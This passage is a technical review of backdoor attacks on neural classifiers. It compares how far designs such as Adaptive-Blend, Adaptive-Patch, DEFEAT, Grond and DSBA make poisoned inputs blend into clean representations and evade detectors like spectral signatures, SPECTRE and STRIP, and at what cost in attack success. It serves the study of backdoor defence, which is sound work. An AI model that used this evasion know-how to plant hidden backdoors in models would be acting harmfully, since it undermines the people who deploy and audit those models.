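On CIFAR-10, the average ASR went from 99.3% to 99.2% and clean accuracy from 90.7% to 90.2%. At all three layers, triggered inputs were now closer to the target class than the nearest other class was. Inputs can meet this criterion and still form their own cluster, so the defences are a more informative test. Xia and colleagues ran activation clustering on equal numbers of clean and triggered test inputs and scored it with F1, which combines the share of triggered inputs it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.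 The F1 score fell from 0.979 to 0.645 at the last hidden layer, and from 0.986 to 0.598 and from 0.997 to 0.546 at the two earlier layers. Flagging every input would score 0.667 on this set. Spectral signatures and a third method, which flags inputs that a small set of clean samples cannot reconstruct well, gave similar results.

This experiment is the comparison needed for the two-network example, because it changed only the loss and kept the trigger, the poisoned share and the architecture the same. The separation that clustering relied on mostly disappeared, while the backdoor's success rate fell by a tenth of a percentage point. Xia and colleagues support this with plots and with a ranking that averages three distance measures, only one of which was minimised in training. The network had not seen the triggered test inputs in training, so the overlap was not confined to memorised samples.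 However, the experiment covers only three detectors, all of which look for a fairly simple difference between the groups.

Xia and colleagues also tried the penalty on the last hidden layer alone. The two groups came together there but stayed apart at earlier layers. At the earliest of the three layers, the difference between the groups was slightly larger than after ordinary training, and activation clustering still had an F1 of 0.962 and spectral signatures 0.985. A network can therefore merge the two groups in a late layer, much as network B does, while the trigger remains easy to find in earlier ones.

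Neural Cleanse is a defence that searches for a small image change that sends every input to one class. It could still reconstruct the patch trigger from the merged networks, particularly on CIFAR-10. This makes sense because the defence depends on the network's input-output behaviour, which the penalty leaves almost unchanged. Another test removed the neurons that respond most strongly to the trigger. In some merged networks, clean accuracy fell almost as fast as the ASR as more neurons were removed. The backdoor and the ordinary task appear to use many of the same neurons in those networks, which is evidence against the idea that a network must learn the backdoor as a separate shortcut.

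### Two attacks that stop short of the target class

Some attacks presented as hidden in the representation don't aim for overlap with clean target-class samples. *DEFEAT* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) combines a nearly invisible trigger with a penalty on the network's hidden layers. It first trains small auxiliary classifiers on several layers of a clean network, then plants the backdoor while penalising the difference between these classifiers' outputs for a clean image and for its triggered copy.

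The penalty compares a triggered horse with the same horse without the trigger. It can't make the two identical at the last hidden layer, because a working backdoor has to keep them apart there. It can at earlier layers, but then the triggered horse still looks like a horse there, and a defender who compares it with clean airplanes would see a difference. So the penalty may well make the trigger harder to notice, but it does not pull triggered inputs towards the target class.

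Across CIFAR-10, GTSRB and a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with three architectures each, the attack's success rate ranged from 98.8% to 99.98%. For ResNet34 on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 92.25%, compared with 92.33% for a clean model. Zhao and colleagues give little evidence about how the network represents triggered inputs, however. They show that maps of the image regions that most influence the network's answer nearly coincide for a clean image and its triggered copy, but they report no clustering score or distance between triggered inputs and the target class. Their results show that the attack resists several defences, but not that triggered inputs overlap with clean target-class samples inside the network.

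In *Backdoor Attack with Mode Mixture Latent Modification*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024) retrain only the last linear layer of a clean, trained network, leaving the feature extractor unchanged. This retraining expands the target class's region into the empty space between classes. At test time, they compute a faint perturbation for each image that moves its representation into that space, part of the way from its own class to the target class.

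On CIFAR-10, the ASR was 100% and the adjusted Rand index was 0.48, compared with 0.74 for BadNet and 0.99 for WaNet, which warps the image. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the ASR was 94% and the index was 0.40, compared with 1.00 for both other attacks. Zhang and colleagues also show a two-dimensional plot in which triggered and clean images lie close together, but the index suggests more separation than the plot does. For two groups of equal size, an index of 0.48 would mean that the clusters match the true split for about 85% of the samples. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that attacks designed for overlap, including Tan and Shokri's, hide better in the representation, and say that their own main aim was to change few weights.

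In an ablation, they also perturbed images until the representations approached those of actual target-class samples, and measured the size of the perturbation needed for a successful attack. The required size rose from 1.28 to 2.90 on CIFAR-10, from 3.14 to 5.77 on GTSRB and from 6.03 to 16.80 on Tiny ImageNet. So a clean feature extractor can place a perturbed horse near the airplanes, but in this attack the perturbation has to be about two to three times as large, which makes the change to the image more visible.

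The attack is a borderline case here. The feature extractor was not trained on any triggered images, and the attacker computes a new perturbation for every image, much as in an adversarial attack on a clean model. The attacker plants only the enlarged target region. The attack shows that a trigger can use features a network already has, which is why no separate trigger detector is needed. It is weaker evidence about what happens when a network has to learn a fixed trigger.

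### Attacks from 2025 and 2026

More recent attacks are designed for several kinds of concealment at once. *DSBA* (Wang, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) attacks self-supervised learning, in which a provider trains a feature extractor (an encoder) on unlabelled images and customers train their own small classifiers on its output. The attacker controls the encoder but not the classifiers, so the encoder must place triggered images where almost any customer's classifier would assign them to the target class. The main term in the loss therefore pulls each triggered image's representation towards a reference computed from real target-class images. This pull is part of how the attack works as well as a way to hide it.

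Moving triggered images towards reference features doesn't guarantee that they overlap with clean images. BadEncoder, an earlier attack on the same kind of model, does this, but Wang and colleagues found that its poisoned samples still formed a distinct cluster. They added a term that penalises differences between the distributions of clean and poisoned representations, including their means and variances, and a generator that adapts the trigger to each image.

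DSBA's attack success rate was between 93.1% and 99.7% across nine combinations of pre-training and downstream data, and clean accuracy changed little. The evidence for overlap is a plot and the results of one detector. In a projection onto the main directions of variation, the poisoned and clean samples form a single cluster. Beatrix, a detector that looks for unusual feature statistics, was 97% accurate against BadEncoder but less than 50% accurate against DSBA. On one of the two data sets, it caught about 4 in 500 poisoned samples and wrongly flagged 22 in 500 clean ones. The plot and detector results together are stronger evidence than a plot alone, but Tang and colleagues' source-specific attack also looked merged in two dimensions, and a method suited to it later separated the groups. Testing a second detector built on a different principle would have made the case stronger.

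Wang and colleagues then removed the terms of the loss one at a time. Without the distribution term, the ASR was 99.51% instead of 99.67%, and clean accuracy was essentially the same. Concealment thus seems not to have lowered ASR or clean accuracy, in line with Xia and colleagues' result. But the comparison covers only accuracy, ASR and the visual quality of the images, so it doesn't show how much of the overlap came from the distribution term and how much from the pull towards the target class.

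Merging the groups at one layer can leave traces in the weights. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu and Koffas, 2025) tested 12 attacks against 17 defences, including several that prune or fine-tune the network. It measured how much each neuron's output changes, on average, when the trigger is added to a clean image. In backdoored networks, the outputs of some neurons changed far more than those of any neuron in a clean network, even when the attack was designed to hide in the representation. Defences that target such neurons were effective. On CIFAR-10, the ASR of SSDT, a source-specific attack that controls training, fell from 90.3% without a defence to an average of 1.2% across five fine-tuning defences. The ASR of DFST, which plants its trigger in the hidden features, fell from 100% to 9.2%.

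The quantity they measured compares a triggered image with its own clean copy, so it can't be zero everywhere in a network with a working backdoor. The change can be concentrated in a few neurons or shared by many. Their own attack, Grond, spreads it out. After each round of training, it finds the neurons most sensitive to changes in their input and resets their weights to the average of their layer. The backdoor has to re-form elsewhere, and over many rounds it spreads across the network. With 5% of the training images poisoned, Grond's ASR was 98.0% without a defence, and it averaged 91.7% across four pruning defences and 93.4% across five fine-tuning defences. With 0.5% poisoned, it was 92.9% without a defence.

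The neurons' prominence therefore looks like another by-product of ordinary training that an attacker can remove with some effort. Xu and Koffas also believe that the overlap in Grond's representations is a by-product, since Grond has no loss term that pulls triggered inputs towards the target class. They argue that representations depend on the input and the weights, so an attack that changes both only slightly should also change the representations less. They call this a hypothesis and support it with figures, which is weaker evidence than Xia and colleagues' comparison of identical setups with and without a penalty.

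Grond's trigger probably contributes as well. The attacker computes one faint pattern, the same for every image, that raises a clean model's score for the target class. This pattern already resembles something networks associate with that class, so the victim model has less to learn. Like the mode-mixture attack, Grond is therefore partly an adversarial attack, and some of its success may come from the pattern alone. If so, the planted behaviour and the blending are both smaller than they appear from the figures.

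All these attackers control the training or at least part of the model. Xia and colleagues also made a preliminary attempt using only the data. They used a clean, trained network to optimise a trigger that sent images to the target class and kept their representations close to it. They then poisoned a training set with that trigger and trained a new network on it normally. They report that this was "not easy", because a newly trained network can always settle on parameters that solve the task more easily and hide the trigger less well.

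## Whether altering the data alone can remove the separation

Removing the separation is harder for an attacker who only supplies data than for one who controls training. They can't add a loss term that rewards overlap, and the ordinary loss doesn't favour it. The victim also picks the architecture, starting weights and optimiser. The attacker therefore needs a data set on which a strong, separate response to the trigger raises the loss, so that ordinary training avoids that response.

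### Conflicting labels and weaker triggers

Qi and colleagues built their two attacks, Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch, on this idea. Both put the trigger on images from all classes, then randomly assign the target label to some of them (payload samples) and leave the others with their true label (regularization samples).

The regularization samples discourage an oversized trigger signal. If the trigger outweighed everything else in an image, the network would assign these samples to the target class too, and its loss on them would be high. To illustrate with the two-number example, let the score be x − kt, so that the trigger shifts it by k. With payload samples alone, the loss keeps falling as k grows. Suppose instead that half of the triggered source-class images have the target label and half keep their own. By symmetry, the loss on them is lowest when their scores are centred on zero,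 which happens at k = 2.

A shift of 2 sends only half of the source-class images to the target class, so the attacker uses a stronger trigger at test time than in the training data. If doubling the trigger's strength doubles the shift, the shift is 4, as in the original example, and the ASR is again 97.7%. Qi and colleagues use weaker triggers in training mainly to recover the ASR lost to the regularization samples. The earlier Blend attack also used weaker triggers in training, but to hide them from people inspecting the images.

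Splitting the images at random addresses the other explanation of separation, the shortcut. One triggered horse is labeled "airplane" and another is labeled "horse", so no rule based on the trigger alone fits both. To fit its training labels, the network has to combine the trigger with details of individual images, and Qi and colleagues expect its representations to mix the two.

TaCT also uses regularization samples, but its labels follow a simple rule, since the trigger changes the label only for images from the source class. Qi and colleagues tested a version of TaCT with the weakened, varied patches of their own attack, and SPECTRE still removed 90% to 99% of its payload samples. This suggests that removing the separation takes unpredictable labels as well as correctly labelled triggered images. But TaCT's payload samples all come from one class, which may itself make them easier to find.

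The triggers also vary between training images. In Adaptive-Blend, each image carries a random part of the blended picture, and in Adaptive-Patch it carries one of several small patches. At test time the attacker uses the whole picture, or more than one patch. This variation is meant to scatter the payload samples so that they don't form a tight cluster, and it doesn't directly address either explanation. If the samples all moved a distance L in the same direction, their average would also move by L. If their movements were spread evenly over four perpendicular directions, the average would move by only L/2, and the variance the poison adds along any one direction, which spectral defences depend on, would fall to about a quarter.

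### How much separation disappeared

On CIFAR-10, with 150 payload samples, Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch both had much lower silhouette scores than any standard attack. Qi and colleagues also ran controls that use similar triggers without regularization samples. The control for Adaptive-Blend was ordinary Blend, and the control for Adaptive-Patch used the same set of patches.

| Attack | Silhouette score | Removed by spectral signatures | Removed by SCAn | Removed by SPECTRE |
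|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blend | 0.261 | 53.8% | 0% | 96.4% |
| Adaptive-Blend | 0.107 | 13.3% | 0% | 6.9% |
| Patches without regularization | not reported | 62.7% | 92.0% | 94.7% |
| Adaptive-Patch | 0.086 | 10.0% | 0% | 0% |

Activation clustering removed no poison in any of the four cases, so its failure against the adaptive attacks is not informative. SCAn had already failed against Blend. The patch comparison is the cleanest because only the regularization samples differ. Without those samples, SPECTRE removed 94.7% of the poison, and with them it removed none. When Qi and colleagues removed either the regularization samples or the varied triggers from Adaptive-Blend, SPECTRE found several times more poison.

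The approach also worked on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, where SPECTRE removed all the poison from a Blend attack and a patch attack but none from their adaptive versions. Adding regularization samples to another attack, which uses scattered pixels as its trigger, cut SPECTRE's elimination rate from 64% to 10%.

SPECTRE's 0% detection rate on Adaptive-Patch may have little to do with overlap. If it had discarded 225 samples at random from the target class, it would have caught about 4.4% of the poison. A rate of exactly 0% suggests that it usually discarded samples from another class, in which case the result isn't evidence of overlap in the target class.

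Spectral signatures is more useful here because it discards 225 samples from every class and so always examines the target class. Its rates of 13.3% for Adaptive-Blend and 10.0% for Adaptive-Patch are two to three times the random rate. They imply a total variation distance between payload samples and clean target-class samples of at least 0.09 and 0.06, respectively, whereas SPECTRE's result for ordinary Blend implies a distance of at least 0.95. These are only lower bounds, and another method might find a larger distance in the adaptive attacks, but the silhouette scores also suggest a large reduction in separation.

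All these figures describe training samples, which carry the weakened trigger. Triggered test inputs carry a stronger one, and Qi and colleagues report no silhouette score for them. Indirect evidence that this difference matters comes from STRIP, a defence that superimposes other images on a suspect image and flags the suspect image if the network's prediction stays unusually confident. STRIP caught 21.3% of Adaptive-Patch's payload samples in the training set but 99.9% of its triggered test inputs, while wrongly flagging about 10% of clean samples in both cases. This shows that the trigger dominates the network's output at test time, and a dominant trigger is the usual explanation for separation. But it doesn't prove that the test inputs form their own cluster, because STRIP examines outputs, not representations. STRIP was less effective against Adaptive-Blend, catching 0.7% of its training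 samples and 7.4% of its test inputs.

### Where separation remained

Qi and colleagues measured the remaining separation by fitting a support vector machine, which finds the flat boundary that best divides two labelled groups, here the poisoned and clean samples. The two groups were much closer together than in the standard attacks, but their distributions still differed. The histograms show the same points used to fit the boundary, so some of the remaining difference may be an effect of the fitting.

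The number of payload samples also matters. With regularization, SPECTRE's elimination rate for Adaptive-Blend stayed below 30% for up to 200 payload samples. As the number approached 1,000, both attacks became much easier to detect. Qi and colleagues' explanation is that the network learns a strong signal for the trigger once the pattern is common enough, despite the regularization samples. Part of the change may come from the detectors, since more payload samples would make detection easier even if the gap between the groups stayed the same. Tran and colleagues' sufficient condition requires a gap of about 14σ for 150 payload samples in a class of 5,000, but only about 6σ for 1,000.

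The architecture made a large difference. The main tests used a small network, ResNet-20. On VGG-16, with the same attacks and data set, spectral signatures removed 59.3% of the Adaptive-Blend poison and 53.3% of the Adaptive-Patch poison while discarding about 3% of the clean samples in the target class. That puts the distance between the groups above 0.5 for both attacks. On MobileNet-V2, spectral signatures removed 3.3% and 2.7% of the poison, slightly less than a random choice would. SPECTRE removed none on either network. A data supplier doesn't know which network the victim will use, so they can't count on the low removal rates seen on MobileNet-V2.

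On GTSRB traffic signs, spectral signatures removed 74.4% of the Adaptive-Patch poison, but also 25.4% of the clean data. This is weaker evidence of separation than it looks, because the defence discards the same number of samples from every class and GTSRB's classes differ a lot in size. If the target class is small, discarding that many samples at random would also remove much of the poison. The same defence removed 43% of the Adaptive-Blend poison, compared with 70.9% for ordinary Blend, so the adaptive design still helped the poison evade removal.

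Altering the data can greatly reduce the separation, at least among the training samples and on some networks. This refutes the claim that every working backdoor trained in the ordinary way must form an obvious cluster. Qi and colleagues do not claim to have eliminated the separation, and they leave open whether an attacker who controls only the data can make poisoned and clean samples fully indistinguishable.

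### Choosing which images to poison

Most attacks pick the images to poison at random. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling* (He, Xing and colleagues, 2023) attributes part of the separation to this choice. For BadNet and Blend on CIFAR-10, the researchers measured how far each chosen image lay from the centre of its own class in a clean network, and how far its triggered version lay from the centre of the target class in the backdoored network. Most randomly chosen images lay close to the centre of their own class, and the triggered versions of the closest ones tended to lie furthest from the centre of the target class.

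This fits the account in which the trigger has to outweigh the evidence for the true class. An image of a typical horse contains more of that evidence than an image of an ambiguous one, so the trigger has to contribute more. The method of He and colleagues therefore trains a substitute network on clean data and poisons the images for which that network is almost equally confident in the true class and the target class. The method places no restrictions on the trigger and can be combined with other attacks.

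They analyse a simplified case in which each class fills a disc of radius r and the attacker poisons one point. With many samples, the squared distance of the poisoned point from the target class, measured in standard deviations of that class, approaches 4d²/r², where d is its distance from the target centre. If the two centres are 3r apart and the trigger's own shift is ignored, this value is 36 for an image at the centre of the source class, 16 for the source-class image nearest the target class, and at most 4 for genuine target-class images. Choosing a borderline image therefore removes more than half of the anomaly, and the trigger has to remove the rest by moving the image towards the target class. However, poisoned points nearer the source centre make the attack more successful, so concealment lowers the attack success rate somewhat. The analysis also treats the positions of the points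 as fixed, whereas a real network rearranges its representations as it trains on the poison.

He and colleagues filtered the training data with spectral signatures, retrained on what was left and measured the new network's ASR. BadNet's ASR was 0.5% when the images to poison were selected at random and 20.2% when they were borderline images. Blend's rose from 43.7% to 55.7%. More poison evidently survived the filter with borderline images, but BadNet still lost most of its effect, so much of the separation probably remained.

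The gains on top of the adaptive attacks were smaller, from 62.0% to 70.1% for Adaptive-Blend and from 93.1% to 93.7% for Adaptive-Patch. The random-selection figures for these two attacks exactly match those Qi and colleagues published for a different network. It is therefore unclear whether both sides of the comparison come from the same experiment, which makes the BadNet and Blend results safer evidence.

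Other work on choosing which images to poison provides less evidence about overlap. *Wicked Oddities* (2024) selects which target-class images to alter and leaves every label correct. Activation clustering failed to detect the poison, and spectral signatures and SPECTRE discarded many clean samples. But the altered images really do belong to the target class, so their closeness to the others is weak evidence of where a triggered horse would fall at test time. *Diversity Matters* (2026) uses a publicly available encoder to choose images, but it aims to make a small amount of poison more effective.

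### Attempts and obstacles since

More recent attacks have not clearly reached full overlap either. *3S-Attack* (2025) aims to hide a trigger in the image, in its frequency spectrum and in the network's features. It reports that its key limitation is incomplete concealment in the features, where activation clustering still detects differences between poisoned and benign samples.

*CatBack* (2025), an attack on tabular data, uses one perturbation to shift as many records as possible towards the target class's region. The spectral signatures defence failed to detect or remove the poison in more than 75% of cases, but this result covers only that defence.

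Some ordinary poisoning attacks show little visible separation even though they weren't designed to hide it. *FLARE* (2024) plotted BadNet samples on CIFAR-10 at several layers, using a variant in which the trigger moves each class to a different target. The poisoned and benign samples separated in shallow and middle layers, but less so in deeper ones. With WaNet's warping trigger, the same variant showed no evident separation at most layers. These results support the shortcut explanation, because the correct output in this variant depends on both the trigger and the image's true class, so a rule based on the trigger alone can't work. In *Where Do Backdoors Live?*, a plot for one attack on a speech model also showed no apparent cluster of poisoned samples.

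Plots like these are weak evidence of overlap. *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions* (2024), which studies attacks on models that complete program code, includes a plot of clean and poisoned samples with no clear separation. Yet for all but one of the paper's attacks, spectral signatures caught more than half of the poison by discarding 2% of the training data, so the distance between the groups was at least 0.48. For the remaining attack, catching 80% of the poison required discarding 60% of the data, so the distance was at least 0.2.

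There is also a theoretical argument that a data-only attacker should keep triggered inputs away from clean ones. Wang, Li and Wong (2026), in *DSA*, assume that the victim's network learns the best possible prediction from the poisoned data. At an input x, its probability for the target class is then

[(1 − ρ)·p(x)·q(x) + ρ·p̃(x)] / [(1 − ρ)·p(x) + ρ·p̃(x)]

where ρ is the poisoned share of the data, p and p̃ are the densities of clean and triggered inputs, and q(x) is the probability that a clean classifier gives to the target class. For a triggered image that a clean classifier still recognises as a horse, q is close to zero. The poisoned network then favours the target class only if p̃/p exceeds (1 − ρ)/ρ, which is 99 for 1% poison. From this they conclude that both a high ASR and high clean accuracy call for triggered inputs in regions where clean data are rare.

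However, the condition applies to inputs, and network B shows that two groups can be far apart as inputs but identical at the last hidden layer. Under the formula, the target class can also win without any distance from clean data if the trigger makes a horse look like an airplane to a clean classifier, because q is then close to 1. *CatBack*'s trigger works partly this way, so, like Grond's, it depends less on the planted behaviour.

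The main experiments on DSA, the attack built on this analysis, include no clustering defence, so they don't test the conclusion about overlap. They do include fine-tuning on clean data, which cut the ASR of Adaptive-Blend on CIFAR-10 to between 0.2% and 3.6% but left DSA's at 60% to 88%. Wang and colleagues attribute such failures to the density of clean data around the triggered inputs. But fine-tuning also cut the ASR of BadNet, whose triggered inputs normally lie far from clean target-class samples, to 5.3% or less, so distance from the target class doesn't by itself protect a backdoor from fine-tuning.

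The victim's training procedure may be the largest obstacle to full overlap. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) confirmed in *Reliable Poisoned Sample Detection against Backdoor Attacks Enhanced by Sharpness Aware Minimization* that poisoning less of the data and using fainter triggers reduce the separation. For the BadNet and Blend attacks, the average AUC of two detectors, activation clustering and SCAn, fell from about 0.98 to about 0.7. AUC is the chance that a detector ranks a random poisoned sample above a random clean one.

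They then trained with sharpness-aware minimization, which looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. In their experiments, this strengthened the response of the neurons that already reacted most to the trigger. Five detectors caught more of the poison when they used the features of a network trained this way, with an average gain of 34.38%. Adaptive-Blend was one of the ten attacks tested, but the average doesn't show the gain against it alone. The same poisoned data can therefore produce more or less separation depending on the optimiser, which the attacker doesn't choose.

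*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) reports a similar difficulty. Its defence trains the network in separate branches, so that the backdoor and the ordinary task end up in different ones. The experimenters attacked it with samples optimised to have features like those of benign samples. The defence cut the ASR from 80.84% to 1.90%. The paper's explanation is that concealment enforced by an attacker's loss transfers poorly to a victim who trains without that loss. The attack was fairly weak, since clean accuracy was only 75.58% before the defence and 90.03% after it, but the explanation still agrees with Xia and colleagues' preliminary attempt at a data-only attack.

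## Whether blending in costs attack success

On CIFAR-10, Adaptive-Blend hid its poisoned samples from SPECTRE, but its attack success rate (ASR) was 76.5%, compared with 89.0% for ordinary Blend. The middle position on separation is that this tradeoff holds generally. On this view, an attacker can avoid separation, but making the trigger less visible inside the network weakens its effect on the output because both come from the same signal.

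The argument that blending in reduces attack success is simple. A trigger works by moving an image's representation across a decision boundary, and a defender can use that movement to find triggered images. If an attacker shortens the movement, fewer images cross the boundary. Attacks would then differ only in where they fall on a single tradeoff curve between reliability and concealment.

### What the two-number example predicts

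In the two-number example, scores centre on +2 for the source class and −2 for the target class. Suppose the trigger lowers the score by k. If the last hidden layer holds only this score, k determines the attack success rate and the total variation distances.

| Shift k | ASR | Distance from the same images without the trigger | Distance from clean target-class images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.0% | 0.68 | 0.68 |
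| 3 | 84.1% | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 97.7% | 0.95 | 0 |
| 5 | 99.9% | 0.99 | 0.38 |
| 6 | 99.997% | 0.997 | 0.68 |

Every reduction in the distance between triggered images and the same images without the trigger lowers the ASR, in line with the middle position. If distance is measured from clean target-class images instead, this trade-off holds only for shifts above 4. Reducing the shift from 6 to 4 removes all of that distance and lowers the ASR by 2.3 points. Reducing it below 4 lowers the ASR further and also leaves triggered images further from the target class, so an attacker gains nothing by doing so.

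The bound on the distance from the target class leads to the same conclusion for any network, since perfect overlap only requires the ASR to equal the network's accuracy on the target class. For BadNet on CIFAR-10, this would mean lowering the ASR from 99.9% to about 91.5%. The drop would be much larger on a data set where the classifier is often wrong. But a defender who inspects only the images that the network assigns to the target class would compare triggered images with correctly classified ones, so an ASR of 100% would be compatible with perfect overlap. Overlap by itself therefore requires little or no loss of ASR.

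A low attack success rate (ASR) itself creates distance. With an ASR of 76.5% and clean accuracy of 91.6%, Adaptive-Blend's triggered test images are at least 0.15 from clean target-class images. The minimum for ordinary Blend is 0.03, though its actual distance is probably much larger. Almost a quarter of Adaptive-Blend's triggered images never reach the target region. These images may not give the attack away, since the network still labels a triggered horse "horse" when the attack fails, but overlap with clean airplanes can't be why they failed.

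### More regularization samples, less detection, less success

Experiments on real networks show a trade-off between blending in and attack success. Qi and colleagues kept 150 payload samples in Adaptive-Blend and varied the number of regularization samples. They ran SPECTRE on each version, removed the samples it flagged and trained a new network on the rest.

| Regularization samples | ASR | Payload samples SPECTRE removed | ASR after removal and retraining |
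|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.0% | 67.3% | 9.1% |
| 50 | 86.5% | 45.3% | 29.2% |
| 100 | 83.9% | 37.1% | 37.9% |
| 150 | 76.5% | 6.9% | 69.0% |
| 200 | 74.1% | 0% | 78.2% |
| 300 | 65.6% | 0% | 57.9% |
| 450 | 56.5% | 0% | 62.8% |

As the number of regularization samples rises to 200, the attack success rate (ASR) falls by 15 points and SPECTRE's elimination rate falls from about two thirds to zero. This is the best evidence for the middle position, because only one part of the attack changes.

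Beyond 200 samples, the ASR falls by another 17.6 points, although SPECTRE already finds nothing. The extra samples may still have increased the overlap, because a detection rate of 0% probably means that SPECTRE again picked the wrong class. Qi and colleagues give no silhouette scores for these versions, so the extra samples may also have reduced the ASR without increasing the overlap.

The effect of blending in on attack success also depends on whether the victim filters the data. Without filtering, regularization samples only hurt the attack, but if the victim runs SPECTRE, they raise the final ASR from 9.1% to between 58% and 78% once there are at least 150 of them.

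Adaptive-Blend's other component, weaker and varied training triggers, made the attack both more successful and harder for SPECTRE to detect. When Qi and colleagues kept the regularization samples but used the full trigger in both training and testing, the ASR was 52.1% and SPECTRE removed 28.0% of the payload samples. With weaker, varied triggers in training, the ASR was 76.5% and SPECTRE removed 6.9%.

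The same happens without regularization samples, though to a lesser degree. Ordinary Blend and a version with weaker, varied training triggers both had an ASR of 89.0%, but SPECTRE removed 96.4% of the payload samples for ordinary Blend and 67.3% for the other version. The exact match in ASR may be a coincidence, but the weaker, varied triggers seem unlikely to have lowered it by more than a few points.

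A defender of the middle position can reply that these detection rates are for training samples, not the stronger triggers used at test time. Qi and colleagues ran further tests with STRIP that support this reply. They attacked one kind of backdoored model, Adaptive-Patch, with four test-time triggers of different strengths and used STRIP to screen the inputs, at a setting that wrongly flagged 10% of clean images.

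| Test-time trigger | ASR | Triggered inputs STRIP caught |
|---|---|---|
| The standard pair of patches | 97.5% | 99.0% |
| A different pair | 86.5% | 70.0% |
| The standard pair, partly transparent | 59.7% | 35.0% |
| A single patch | 25.6% | 5.3% |

Here the ASR and the detection rate rise together. With the standard pair, at most 1% of triggered inputs can both succeed and escape STRIP. With the partly transparent pair, at least 24.7% do (59.7% minus 35.0%), so an attacker who expects STRIP would choose the trigger with the lower ASR. But STRIP examines outputs, and a trigger has to influence the output to work, so the link between influence and visibility is nearly built into this test. The result is therefore less informative about a defender who looks for a separate cluster.

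*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), whose attack plants backdoors in a model's weights, also describes a trade-off between stealth and attack strength that depends on the attacker's aims.

### How much the price varies

The loss in attack success from blending in varies across data sets. The most useful comparison is between Blend and Adaptive-Blend, because they use the same trigger image within each experiment. Qi and colleagues tested them on three data sets, including Imagenette, the ten-class subset of ImageNet. Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) tested both at two poisoning rates on a larger network in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, which compares ten attacks.

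| Experiment | Data set | Blend ASR | Adaptive-Blend ASR | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues, 0.3% | CIFAR-10 | 89.0% | 76.5% | 12.5 |
| | GTSRB | 86.4% | 82.2% | 4.2 |
| | Imagenette | 93.1% | 60.8% | 32.3 |
| Tajalli and colleagues, 0.3% | CIFAR-10 | 94.8% | 87.9% | 6.9 |
| | CIFAR-100 | 88.6% | 82.0% | 6.6 |
| | Tiny ImageNet | 84.2% | 81.6% | 2.6 |
| | Imagenette | 73.5% | 54.4% | 19.1 |
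| Tajalli and colleagues, 5% | CIFAR-10 | 99.8% | 53.9% | 45.9 |
| | CIFAR-100 | 99.7% | 90.6% | 9.1 |
| | Tiny ImageNet | 99.4% | 96.4% | 3.0 |
| | Imagenette | 98.9% | 94.9% | 4.0 |

Adaptive-Blend always does worse, by 3 to 46 points. Tajalli and colleagues trained each model in their main experiments only once, so differences of a few points may be noise. The two groups may also count regularization samples differently in the poisoning rate.

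Part of the variation in ASR loss at the 0.3% rate probably comes from the number of payload samples. On CIFAR-10, Qi and colleagues found that Blend had an ASR of 69.7% and Adaptive-Blend 18.1% with 50 payload samples, compared with 81.4% and 58.2% with 100, and 89.0% and 76.5% with 150. The gap shrinks from 52 points to 23 to 12.5. The current version of Imagenette has fewer than 10,000 training images, so 0.3% is only about 30 images, and both studies found the largest loss at that rate on this dataset. Tiny ImageNet has about 100,000 training images and the smallest loss.

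When an attacker can alter only a fixed number of images, blending in lowers attack success by more than the table shows. On CIFAR-10, Adaptive-Blend needs 150 regularization samples in addition to its 150 payload samples. Using all 300 as ordinary Blend payload samples would give an ASR of 95.3%, almost 19 points above Adaptive-Blend's, although SPECTRE would remove 98.7% of them.

In the only well-controlled comparison of patch triggers on CIFAR-10, blending in barely lowered the attack success rate (ASR). Adaptive-Patch had an ASR of 98.8%, compared with 100.0% for Qi and colleagues' control without regularization samples. For a trigger made of scattered pixels, adding regularization samples lowered the ASR from 87.7% to 73.8%.

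Other comparisons don't isolate the effect of blending in on attack success because the attacks also differ in other ways. On GTSRB, BadNet had an ASR of 99.5% and Adaptive-Patch had 63.1%, but the two attacks used different patches, and Adaptive-Patch altered three times as many images. Qi and colleagues attribute Adaptive-Patch's lower ASR on GTSRB than on CIFAR-10 to GTSRB's larger number of classes. On Imagenette, a single-patch attack had an ASR of 98.3% and Adaptive-Patch had 85.7%, but the triggers again differed, and Adaptive-Patch again altered three times as many images.

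Adaptive-Patch can also fail completely. At the 0.3% rate, Tajalli and colleagues measured an ASR of 3.0% on CIFAR-100, 0.3% on Tiny ImageNet and 0.6% on Imagenette, while BadNet reached 86.7% to 99.8% on the same data sets. Adaptive-Patch's silhouette scores on CIFAR-100 and Imagenette were close to zero, but only because there was hardly any backdoor to separate. Tajalli and colleagues make this point in general, and their repeated WaNet runs illustrate it. The ASR ranged from 63.6% to 99.8% depending on the random seed, and the two weaker runs also left smaller traces in the weights.

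### Overlap or contradictory labels

Even when the comparison is well controlled, it doesn't show why the ASR falls. Regularization samples bring triggered and clean samples closer together, but they also teach the network that the trigger often doesn't change the label. Either the overlap or the contradictory labels could lower the ASR, and the drop would be a result of blending in only if the overlap caused it.

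The theory suggests that contradictory labels, rather than overlap, reduce attack success, since the bound predicts almost no reduction from overlap. Training-controlled attacks, which reward overlap without any contradictory labels, also support this explanation. Xia and colleagues penalized the distance between triggered inputs and the target class, which lowered the average ASR on CIFAR-10 by only a tenth of a percentage point.

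Two further results from data-only attacks fit the same explanation. If overlap were what reduced the ASR, attacks that remained more separated should have succeeded more often. For Adaptive-Patch, the reverse happened when Qi and colleagues changed the network:

| Network | ASR of Adaptive-Patch | Payload samples removed by spectral signatures |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 97.5% | 10.0% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 96.4% | 2.7% |
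| VGG-16 | 63.6% | 53.3% |

On VGG-16, the attack lost a third of its success and was still fairly visible. There is no control without regularization samples for this network, so the patches may just work less well there. Adaptive-Blend also remained visible on VGG-16, and its ASR was 72% to 77% on all three networks.

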